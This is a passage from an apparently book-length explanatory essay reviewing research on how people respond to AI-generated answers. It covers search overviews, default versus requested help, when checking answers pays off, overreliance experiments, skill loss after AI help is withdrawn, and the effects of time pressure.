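The best data on unrequested AI help come from search engines. In 2024, Google began placing *AI Overviews*, short AI-written answers, at the top of many results pages. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed the web browsing of 900 American adults through March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an overview. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

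The people in this study weren't randomly assigned to see overviews, and Google shows overviews more often for longer searches and for questions. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may not need to visit a website, with or without an overview. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and form of each search and for differences between people, but they make no causal claim. They collected the results pages in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March.

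In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) report an experiment with 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in the Chrome browser. Participants installed an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks in early 2026. For some participants, chosen at random, the extension also removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group saw Google as usual.

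About 42% of searches triggered an overview. On those searches, people clicked ordinary results an average of 0.38 times when they saw the overview and 0.61 times when the extension hid it, so the overview cut clicks by about 38%. Searches that ended without any click were 33% more common with the overview. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the overview caused the difference. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen give slightly larger figures: 39.8% for the drop in clicks and 34.5% for the rise in searches without a click.

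The loss of clicks came mainly from searches where the overview appeared at the very top of the page, and the first three ordinary results lost the most. Clicks on ads and the number of searches people made did not change.

Hiding the overviews didn't measurably change how easily people felt they found information or how good they thought the results were. Most participants didn't work out what the extension had changed. These results weaken the claim that people click less because overviews serve them much better. Overviews may still be useful, since a survey after two weeks could miss a few seconds saved on each search. Fewer clicks also mean that people consulted fewer sources they could have used to check an answer.

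The researchers sent another group to Google's AI Mode, which replaces the results page with a conversation. Many of these participants dropped out, although they lost a bonus payment if they removed the extension early, and many others installed rival extensions to get around it. So people do reject an AI default when it disrupts a familiar task badly enough. An overview is easier to tolerate because the ordinary results are still underneath. Because so many participants left, the behaviour of those who stayed is weak evidence about users in general.

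UCLA Anderson Review cites a much-quoted figure from the research firm SparkToro, which found that as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click through to a public website. That figure includes searches with no AI summary, so it can't be used to measure the effect of AI.

An AI answer doesn't necessarily draw readers away from its sources. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) describes a randomised trial that The Washington Post ran on its own website in late 2024. Of 37,561 readers who used the site's search, 10,922 saw an AI answer above the usual results, citing up to five of the newspaper's articles. The paper concludes that AI search spread readers' collective attention more widely and increased their consumption of shared information. The newspaper had an interest in sending readers to its articles, which may partly explain the difference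 from Google, but the two experiments also measured different things.

### Automatic help compared with help on request

Both search experiments compared showing an AI answer automatically with showing none. They therefore measured the effect of having an AI answer on the page, which is not quite the same as the effect of making it the default. To isolate the effect of the default, researchers would need another group who could get the same answer by pressing a button.

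Google's overview reduced average clicks per search from 0.61 to 0.38. Suppose that people had to press a button to see it, that a third of them would, and that it would affect them as much as it affects everyone else. Average clicks would then fall only to about 0.53. The other two thirds of the drop would come from showing the overview by default to people who had not asked for it. If everybody would press the button, the default would account for none of the drop. The share who would press it is unknown, so we can't determine from the experiment how much of the drop the default caused.

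Some recent laboratory studies come closer to comparing AI help that is on by default with help that users must request. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people solving puzzles to get no AI help, help when they pressed a button, or help that arrived after they had been idle for a while. The comparison is not exact, because participants in the last group set the length of the idle period themselves, a choice software companies rarely give users when they switch on a feature.

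*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a forecasting task that varies the effort needed to get advice. In some rounds, participants automatically see recommendations from two AI systems. In others, one system's advice is optional, and participants must enter a four-character code and wait ten seconds to see it. This lets the researchers distinguish people who didn't want the advice from people who wanted it but gave up. Data on ordinary products seldom show this difference, because a person who never opens an assistant may have disliked it or may not have been able to find it.

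*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tests an AI that volunteers advice on six of eight tasks and stays silent on the other two. The advice is always correct, so any change in how people treat it must come from sometimes getting none. The comparison group receives advice on every task, so this experiment also does not test help on request.

There is some evidence that people are selective about AI advice when they have to ask for it. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants answered questions and could request advice from an AI. They requested it substantially less often when money depended on their answers. The paper also reports that AI advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong. When advice appears automatically, users can't choose to request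 less of it when they have more to lose, and those who would rather think first have to look away from it.

### The case for default help

The most practical argument for switching AI on by default is that people can't benefit from a feature they never find. Large programs have hundreds of commands, and most users learn only a handful. If Dana had never heard that her word processor could summarise a long document, an off-by-default setting would have kept the tool from her just as a hidden menu kept the Classic plan from Australians.

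Default help may also be most useful to people with the least skill or confidence. Someone who doesn't know how to phrase a search or build a spreadsheet formula can ask in ordinary words. Even Ghosh and colleagues accept that letting people "just ask" lowers barriers to knowledge, though they worry that users will lose the habit of working things out. People who need this help are also less likely to look through the settings to turn it on.

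Screen space is limited and a company has to put something first, so placing AI at the bottom of the page would also steer people, but away from it. On this view, a company can reasonably lead with whatever it thinks will help most people, as long as those who disagree can easily get rid of it. Notion's field and the Classic plan fail that condition, whatever the merits of the AI itself.

The argument about less skilled users is plausible but poorly tested. Agarwal and Sen found no benefit to users' search experience from AI Overviews, but they admitted only people who had visited Google at least ten times and 25 different websites in the previous 20 days, and who could install a browser extension. Those people already knew how to search, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who struggle to find the right website. Such people would have the most to gain from a ready answer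 and perhaps the most trouble noticing that it was wrong.

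## Why users accept an answer instead of checking it

Dana now has a finished two-page draft, with a backlog of repairs given as the cause. Checking it would take effort, but she can accept it as is, and it already reads well.

### One complete answer

When two search results disagree, the reader can see that the question is open. A chatbot's single reply doesn't normally list what it left out. Ghosh and colleagues argue that users can therefore mistake a selection of views for an objective answer, and that counterarguments and less popular views become hard to find. A second chatbot may leave out the same things. Ghosh and colleagues cite a test in which models from different families were asked for a metaphor for time, and all gave one of the same two answers.

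They also note that replies often end by offering several next steps. These offers give users a sense of control but don't prompt them to challenge what they have just read. When the chatbot offers to turn Dana's report into slides, it treats the report as correct.

Ghosh and colleagues did not measure how often users challenge an answer, and objecting can take little effort. Dana could type "What else could explain this?" in a few seconds, but she will do so only if she suspects that something is missing. A well-organised page gives her little reason to suspect that.

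Links to sources should make a chatbot's answers easier to check, but they can also make people feel that checking is unnecessary. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes research by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in their answers and seemed to make the AI's reply more credible. It also cites research in which people often didn't open the links. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with each of several chatbots. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction stayed high even with chatbots whose references were less accurate.

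Users who don't open a source link aren't necessarily careless. A reader can learn something just by seeing that a figure comes from a national statistics office, and someone with an idle question may not mind a wrong answer. Layout also seems to matter. *When Should I Trust This?* cites evidence that people engage more with sources when the supporting text is built into the answer, for example behind a dropdown button. This saves them only a few seconds, which suggests that even small differences in effort affect whether people check.

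### When checking is worth the effort

A simple rule shows how this cost compares with the benefit. Checking pays when

*c* < (1 − *p*) × *d* × *L*

Here *c* is the effort of checking, *p* is the chance the answer is right, *d* is the chance a check would catch an error, and *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong answer. The right-hand side is the average loss a check prevents.

Suppose a check takes Dana three minutes and catches 80% of errors, and a missed error would take her 20 minutes to correct. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, a check saves her an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 minutes, which is less than the three minutes it takes. If the chatbot is right 70% of the time, a check saves her an average of 4.8 minutes, so checking is worthwhile. She breaks even when the chatbot is right about 81% of the time.

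These numbers are invented, but they show how a chatbot's design can affect whether users check its answers. A link that takes Dana straight to the relevant passage might cut the time needed for a check to one minute, which would make checking worthwhile even when an answer has a 90% chance of being right. A confident tone can change the value of *p* she uses, because she can act only on what she believes about the chatbot's accuracy. If she believes it is right 90% of the time when it is actually right 70% of the time, she skips a check that would have saved her nearly two minutes on average.

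The loss may also fall on somebody else. If the board acts on Dana's report and hires repair crews it doesn't need, the housing association might lose far more than 20 minutes, say 100. At 90% accuracy, a check is then worth eight minutes to the association but only 1.6 to Dana. She can skip it without being lazy or gullible, even though skipping it leaves her employer worse off.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this problem mathematically, with a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how carefully to check the result. The value of catching an error is the sum of the reward for success and the penalty avoided, multiplied by the worker's chance of getting the task right on a second attempt, minus the effort of redoing it. So noticing that the repairs explanation is wrong is worth less to Dana if she can't work out the real one.

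In this model, small differences in the ability to spot errors can produce large differences in behaviour. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, a check saves Dana an average of 4 × *d* minutes, where *d* is the share of errors she catches. Since a check takes three minutes, it is worthwhile only if she catches more than 75% of errors. She would therefore check every answer if she caught 76% of errors, but none if she caught 74%. Huang and colleagues conclude that AI can make good checkers more valuable to an employer and weaker ones less valuable, even if everyone acts rationally and the AI raises the basic success rate. The model assumes idealised workers, and real people are unlikely to calculate so exactly.

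### Testing the rule with mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested whether people check an AI's answers more when checking takes less effort or brings more benefit. Earlier experiments had generally found that people accepted just as many wrong answers when an AI explained its answers. The researchers suspected that reading the explanations had taken about as much effort as doing the task.

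Across five studies, 731 people worked on mazes with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested which exit was correct. It was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

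When the route wasn't highlighted, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting it made no detectable difference in the easy mazes or in the medium ones, where the researchers had expected a benefit. It did reduce overreliance in the hardest mazes, which measured 50 squares by 50. Tracing a highlighted route through a maze that size takes far less effort than solving it.

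In the second study, some people got the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the route highlighted, and did no better than people who got no explanation. In the third study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made errors obvious. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but it was shown to only 15 people.

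In the fourth study, 114 participants earned a bonus of one cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. In the last study, 76 people put a higher value on explanations that were easy to follow and on explanations for harder mazes.

These results support the idea that people check more when checking takes little effort or when they have more to lose from a mistake. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as showing that explanations helped only when verifying an answer took less effort than solving the task. The results from the medium mazes suggest that the saving in effort also has to be fairly large.

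A maze is unusually easy to check, because a route either crosses a wall or doesn't. A chatbot's explanation of Dana's complaint figures could be clear, detailed and wrong, and reading it more carefully wouldn't tell her that the association had changed how it counts complaints. The rule also assumes that people act on what they find. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people noticed that an assistant was steering their shopping but still often chose the product it promoted. That choice isn't necessarily a mistake, as following a route through a wall would be, because the promoted product may be a good one.

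### When the chatbot gives wrong answers on purpose

Shaw and Nave studied whether people accept answers from an actual chatbot. In their first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people say 10.

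The researchers randomly assigned 121 people to work alone and gave the other 238 a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they were free to use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, in random order. It stated both confidently, with a short explanation.

People opened the chat on 54.4% of the puzzles where it would give a right answer and 52.8% of those where it would give a wrong one. When they used it, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. The table shows how this affected their scores, which include the puzzles where they didn't open the chat.

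| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot gives right answers | 71.0% |
| Chatbot gives wrong answers | 31.5% |

At the end of the test, people with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 among those who had worked alone. Their confidence didn't fall significantly if the chatbot had given them more wrong answers. People with more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

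Another experiment, Study 3, tested whether money and feedback would make people more careful. It had 450 participants, recruited online. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. The other group got neither the rewards nor the feedback.

Money and feedback together more than doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected, from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed slightly more of the right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad rather than more suspicious overall.

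Wrong advice still lowered accuracy considerably, even in the group with money and feedback. That group got 45.5% right on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong and 64.2% right when no chatbot was available, a difference of about 19 points. The other group got 30.7% and 42.4%, a difference of about 12 points. The comparison is rough because each participant answered only one puzzle without the chatbot. Shaw and Nave also changed money and feedback together, so their experiment can't show which made people more careful.

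### Surrender or sensible deference

Wharton, the business school where Shaw and Nave work, drew a strong conclusion from the first experiment: "The danger wasn't AI. It was deference to AI" (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Because the researchers chose at random which answers would be wrong, the experiment is good evidence that the chatbot's answers changed what people submitted. It is weaker evidence about why people followed those answers, or whether doing so was unreasonable.

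Deferring to the chatbot lowered scores on some puzzles but raised them by more on others. If about half of the chatbot's answers were right, people who had it averaged roughly 51%, compared with 45.8% for those who worked alone. If people behaved the same way at other levels of accuracy, having the chatbot would raise the average score whenever more than about 36% of its answers were right. But every mistake counts equally in an average, and outside a laboratory one confident mistake about a medicine could outweigh many correct answers to trivia.

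Participants also had no warning that the researchers had planted errors. Those who had found ChatGPT nearly always right in the past had a good reason to believe it. In the first experiment, participants earned nothing extra for a correct answer and received no feedback, so a mistake had almost no consequences for them. Under the checking rule, people should seldom check when they think errors are rare and matter little. The rule also predicts the direction of the change in Study 3, where money made errors more costly and participants learned from feedback how common errors were.

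The 79.8% figure also overstates how often the chatbot talked people out of a correct answer. The error planted in the chatbot's answers was the one people already tended to make on these puzzles, and people who worked alone got more than half of them wrong. People also chose whether to open the chat, and those who did may have been stuck.

A rough calculation shows how often the chatbot misled people who would otherwise have been right. If the chat window had no effect on people who left it closed, the whole fall in accuracy, 14.3 percentage points, came from the 52.8% of puzzles on which people opened it. Dividing the fall by that share gives about 27 points, so for every 100 times people consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they lost about 27 correct answers that they would have given on their own. Most of the others who followed it would have been wrong anyway. The effect is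 still large, but it is about a third of what the following rate seems to imply.

The puzzles are a disputed measure of good thinking. Levy (2022), in *What does the CRT measure?*, argues that their wording works like a misleading recommendation, and that some people get them wrong because they are more willing to accept what others seem to be telling them. Most of what anyone knows comes from other people, so this willingness is usually sensible. Levy compares such a person to a detective who reasons well from misleading evidence and accuses the wrong suspect. The puzzles are also harder than they look. Levy cites a multiple-choice version that left out the tempting answer, and people still chose wrongly 27% of the time.

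Levy was writing about the wording of the puzzles, but his argument applies even more directly to a chatbot, which makes its recommendation openly. Shaw and Nave accept part of this argument, writing that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when a system is statistically superior to the person using it.

Rational deference may not fully explain why users accept a chatbot's answers. Even with money at stake and feedback after every puzzle, people followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers. But they had to solve the puzzle themselves to reject a wrong answer, and some may have known that the chatbot was unreliable without being able to do better.

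Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from the answers people gave. Across their experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong submitted its answer 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave classed all of these cases as surrender. That figure includes anyone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. To tell people who barely checked the answer from those who checked it and missed the error, researchers would need to record what people did before they answered, such as whether they tried the puzzle first or how long they spent on the chatbot's reasoning.

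### Would a default make people accept more?

People in Shaw and Nave's study saw the chatbot's answers only if they chose to ask. The study's figures therefore can't show whether people would have accepted more or fewer wrong answers if the answers had appeared by default.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, comes closer to testing this. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, and let them decline to answer any question. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so accepting its advice could rarely improve a score.

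In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask it for advice. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered correctly 27.5% of the time and people with AI 9.2%. The AI therefore replaced some correct answers with wrong ones, as well as filling in answers people would otherwise have left blank. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it when no money was at stake.

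In the fourth experiment, participants had to request the advice. The fifth was the same except that the advice appeared automatically. In both experiments, some participants could win or lose ten cents per answer. The table shows the results for participants who had access to AI.

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| Advice shown automatically, no money at stake | 1% | 7% |
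| Advice on request, money at stake | 8% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically, money at stake | 7% | 14% |

People did slightly worse when the advice appeared automatically, but these were separate experiments with different participants, so the small differences may be due to chance. Showing the advice automatically also exposed people to only a little more of it, because with no money at stake, those who had to ask for advice did so for 5.27 of the six questions on average. Shaw and Nave's participants consulted the chatbot on only about half of their puzzles, so an automatic answer would have reached many more people who hadn't asked for one. Nobody knows whether those people would have followed it as readily as the people who asked.

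In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) showed all 199 participants the chatbot's answer by default and observed who checked it. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions, and the chatbot was wrong on three. Participants could look anything up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. They earned ten pence for each answer, right or wrong.

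Many people still accepted wrong answers. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some checked every answer and others checked none. This looks more like habit than a separate decision about each answer. But the same pattern could arise if users can't tell which answers are doubtful, because their general opinion of chatbots is then their only estimate of accuracy, and they will apply it to every question.

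The researchers also compared a neutral chatbot with one that wrote in a warm, friendly style. People agreed with the warm one more often when it was wrong, even though it hadn't flattered their opinions. Participants who consulted another AI system tended to answer more accurately, but those who searched the web did not. This suggests that chatbots don't always repeat each other's mistakes, at least on factual questions with one right answer. It doesn't show that a second chatbot is the better check, because participants chose where to look.

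### What happens when the help is taken away

People who accept answers without working through them also lose practice. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomised experiments, with 1,222 participants in total, on how people performed after losing access to AI.

In the first experiment, participants solved 12 problems with fractions. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and get the correct result. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 74% of people who had never had it. They also skipped more of them, 20% compared with 11%. Skipping saved time but earned nothing, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers took skipping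 as a sign of giving up.

The researchers point out a flaw in this comparison. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could solve three without understanding fractions. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 with AI. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were weak at fractions, which would have made the AI look more harmful than it was.

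The second experiment corrected this by testing everyone on three easy problems before anyone got help. It also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, and removed it when the AI was removed, so that any difference wouldn't come simply from a change in the screen. The AI group solved 71% of problems and the control group 77%, a smaller gap than before but still statistically significant. The AI group skipped 10% of problems and the control group 7%, a difference small enough to be chance.

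In the third experiment, people answered questions on short reading passages. Those who had just lost the AI got 76% right and skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 89% and 1% in the control group, whose sidebar had contained general test-taking tips. The evidence that people perform worse just after losing AI help is therefore fairly consistent, but the evidence that they give up more easily is mixed.

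How people used the AI may have affected how well they did later. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%. Access to an AI they didn't use can't have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Such differences could also explain part of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

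Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who get them don't find out what they can do alone. Lack of practice is a simpler explanation for the lower scores, since the control group had worked through every problem themselves, while many people in the AI group had copied the results. The experiments don't separate these explanations. They also lasted only about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether the effect would last until the next day or grow with months of use.

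*Faster Completion, Less Learning* contrasts generative AI with calculators, spreadsheets and search engines, which it says saved students a great deal of time without a similar loss of knowledge. It attributes the difference to cognitive surrender, arguing that the older tools left the reasoning to the student. As in Shaw and Nave's experiments, this explanation is inferred from results, and a student who remembers less may have thought too little about the problem or may have practised less.

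Someone in Dana's position could find answers harder to check as she loses practice, because both the chance of catching an error and the time a check takes depend on how well she knows the subject. If she let the chatbot interpret the complaint figures every year, she might eventually stop noticing when an explanation didn't fit them. By the checking rule, she would then have less reason to check. No experiment has yet followed people long enough to find out whether this happens.

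## How deadlines change the use of AI answers

Time is more valuable just before a deadline. If Dana's report is due at five o'clock, a minute at ten to five might be worth two the next morning, when she could correct a mistake at leisure. Her three-minute check then takes up the equivalent of six minutes. If the chatbot is right 70% of the time, the check saves her only 4.8 minutes on average, so she skips it, although it would have been worthwhile the day before. The deadline lowers the accuracy at which checking stops being worthwhile from about 81% to 62.5%.

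This assumes that she would correct the mistake after the deadline. If her manager was going to read the draft immediately and send it back, the 20 minutes of corrections would also fall before five o'clock and count double, so checking would be as worthwhile as it is without a deadline. A deadline therefore discourages checking most when errors would be found only after it has passed. It can also make checking impossible, for example when a check takes three minutes and only two remain.

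However much time Dana has, she could ask the chatbot before looking at the complaint figures or after working out her own explanation.

### An experiment on time and timing

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied both in an experiment with 393 people in the United States. Participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water contamination it had caused. In return, the city would drop its lawsuits and give up future claims. They had seven documents, including a leaked estimate of the clean-up costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder. The documents conflicted, and some were irrelevant or untrustworthy. Everyone had to explain their decision in an essay.

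Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. In a pilot study with no time limit, people had taken 20 minutes on average. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of access to a GPT-4o chatbot loaded with all the documents: early (only the first third of their time), late (only the last third), continuous, or none.

An essay earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement about a document's trustworthiness. It lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument. A language model graded the essays, and one of the researchers scored 100 participants' essays by hand and got similar results. The table shows the average scores, with standard errors in brackets to indicate roughly how far each average might be off by chance.

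| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | Gain from extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.80 (0.47) | 4.51 (0.41) | 0.71 |
| Continuous | 3.49 (0.41) | 4.71 (0.41) | 1.22 |
| Late | 1.86 (0.41) | 5.77 (0.42) | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 (0.41) | 5.76 (0.41) | 3.01 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote higher-scoring essays when they had 10 minutes, but people who started without it did better when they had 30 minutes.

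There is strong evidence that the effect of when people have access to a chatbot depends on how much time they have (p < 0.001). This interaction is modest, explaining about 5% of the variation in scores after allowing for the other factors, compared with about 13% for the time available. The evidence for differences between particular groups is weaker. With 10 minutes, people with early or continuous access scored between half and two thirds of a standard deviation higher than those with late access, but neither group reliably outscored people with no chatbot. With 30 minutes, no two groups differed by a statistically significant amount.

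The evidence for the second half of the reversal looks stronger when groups are combined. With 30 minutes, the two groups that had the chatbot from the start scored about 1.2 points lower on average than the two that began alone, with a standard error of roughly 0.4. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large, but the groups were combined after the results were known. The experiment gives good reason to suspect that early AI help lowers the quality of unhurried work, and another experiment should test it.

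Late access had no measurable effect on the scores of people with 30 minutes, but it made their essays less one-sided. Zhi and colleagues measured one-sidedness as the gap between the number of arguments for the offer and the number against. The gap averaged 3.42 with late access and 4.41 with none, although both groups made about the same number of arguments. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added an average of about two arguments in its favour after the chatbot became available, including one who had just asked it whether the city should accept.

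Essays scored higher for making more arguments, so one with three excellent points could score lower than one with five ordinary ones. The experiment also doesn't measure how often people accept wrong answers, because the researchers found no case in their tests of the chatbot misrepresenting a document. It doesn't test a default either, since everyone with access had to type a question.

### What people remembered

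After the essay, participants summarised the main idea of each of the seven documents from memory. With 10 minutes, every group remembered about two. With 30 minutes, people with no chatbot remembered 2.99 on average, compared with 2.56 for late access, 2.23 for early access and 2.03 for continuous access. Only the difference between continuous access and none was statistically significant. People with continuous access were also worse at judging which documents were trustworthy, with 34% correct compared with 44% for people without a chatbot.

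The timing of access made no detectable difference on true-or-false questions about facts in the documents. Continuous access seems to have made people less able to recall what they had read or judge where it came from, without affecting their ability to recognise facts.

Participants didn't seem to notice these effects, since their ratings of their own critical thinking did not differ significantly between the four kinds of access. People with 30 minutes rated themselves somewhat higher than people with 10. The rating scale asked mainly about general habits, such as whether someone examines the logic of an argument, so writing one essay might not have changed the answers much. Still, a company that relied on users' ratings of their own thinking would have missed the differences in recall.

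### Why extra time helped some people more

In each group with access to the chatbot, only 4% to 15% of people pasted any of its text into their essays. The effect of early access must therefore have come mainly from something other than copying.

The researchers counted the valid arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies to that person. Without a chatbot, people given 30 minutes made 2.10 more of these arguments than people given 10 minutes. With late access, the increase was 1.80. For people who started with the chatbot, it was only 0.28 with early access and 0.07 with continuous access.

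Participants who had 30 minutes and continuous access to the chatbot received more valid arguments than they used. The chatbot's replies contained an average of 6.73, but the participants' essays contained only 4.42. These participants also went back to the sources less, opening 2.42 documents while they wrote, compared with 3.63 for people without a chatbot.

Zhi and colleagues suggest that the first replies acted as an anchor, a starting point that people didn't move far from even when they had time. The finding that people with early access to the chatbot scored 1.26 points lower than those with late access supports this, since both groups had 20 minutes without it, though that gap alone could be due to chance. A simpler possibility is that a good summary made people feel they had finished, so they stopped looking. The logs of what people opened and wrote fit either explanation.

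The chatbot was least useful to people who got it with about three minutes left in a 10-minute task. They needed that time to finish writing, and 38% of them said they had barely used the chatbot or had avoided it.

### Thirty seconds for each puzzle

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 228 people 30 seconds for each reasoning puzzle and let 257 others take as long as they liked. As before, using the chatbot was optional, and the researchers sometimes had it give wrong answers. One puzzle, placed at random, came without the chatbot.

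| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed its right answers | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed its wrong answers | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit made people less accurate, but it did not make them consult or follow the chatbot more often. Accuracy fell by 14 points without the chatbot and by 13 with it, which suggests that the drop came from hurried thinking in general rather than greater reliance on AI. Shaw and Nave counted a puzzle as wrong if time ran out, which may partly explain why people followed a smaller share of the chatbot's right answers. Someone still reading the chatbot's answer at the 30-second mark would have had no time to submit it.

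A separate analysis of all their experiments combined seems to contradict this. It found that time pressure increased surrender relative to what Shaw and Nave call offloading (odds ratio 3.19, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88), which here means consulting the chatbot, rejecting its wrong answer and solving the puzzle. Under time pressure, the share of such cases fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%. The share in which people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one rose by about eight points, while the share in which they adopted its error rose by only about four. Most of the drop in offloading therefore came from people who still resisted the chatbot but no longer had time to find the right answer.

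Under time pressure, the chatbot also had to be right less often to be worth using. With no time limit, people who used it at least twice got 80.0% of puzzles right when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. With a 30-second limit, they got 71.3% and 12.1%. People who used it once or never got 51.5% right without the limit and 34.0% with it. Frequent users would therefore outscore the others if the chatbot was right more than about 52% of the time without the limit, but only about 37% of the time with it. This is a rough estimate, because people chose how much to use the chatbot and the two groups differed in other ways. It is consistent with the essay experiment, in which having a chatbot at the start looked most valuable to people in a hurry.

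### Advice before or after a first answer

An earlier study found that time pressure did increase reliance on AI, but only under some conditions. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people were asked to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying written rules. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some people saw its advice together with the puzzle, while others had to answer first and could change their answer when the advice appeared.

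The 316 participants in the main experiment worked for 20 minutes. Those under time pressure saw one clock for the whole session and another showing the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. In the table, poor advice means a recommendation that was wrong or second-best. A second-best medicine earned half a point.

| | Followed poor advice | Seconds per puzzle | Average score per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
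| No AI, no clocks | – | 86 | 0.66 |
| No AI, clocks | – | 44 | 0.51 |
| Advice first, no clocks | 41% | 76 | 0.77 |
| Advice first, clocks | 59% | 41 | 0.74 |
| Own answer first, no clocks | 36% | 79 | 0.79 |
| Own answer first, clocks | 44% | 55 | 0.76 |

When the advice came first, time pressure significantly raised the share of poor advice that people followed, from 41% to 59%, but their scores hardly changed. Hurried people without AI averaged 0.51, while the AI alone would have averaged 0.70, so following it was often the best they could do. Because people are less able to outperform the AI under a deadline, not all of the increase counts as overreliance.

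Answering before seeing the advice also took longer. At these speeds, someone under time pressure would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with advice first and about 22 with their own answer first. Multiplying by the average scores gives roughly 22 points with advice first and 17 with their own answer first. In an emergency room, where the next patient is waiting, a slower method that prevents some errors could do less good overall, though it might be worth the delay if a single error could kill someone.

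Swaroop and colleagues had first tested the same 159 people both with and without a timer. Time pressure did not significantly increase reliance on poor advice, but the comparison was blurred because people who had worked against the timer kept their hurried habits after it was removed. If the same thing happens at work, a person who has spent the week rushing may keep skipping checks even when there is time for them. The experiment lasted less than an hour, so it can't show how long such habits persist.

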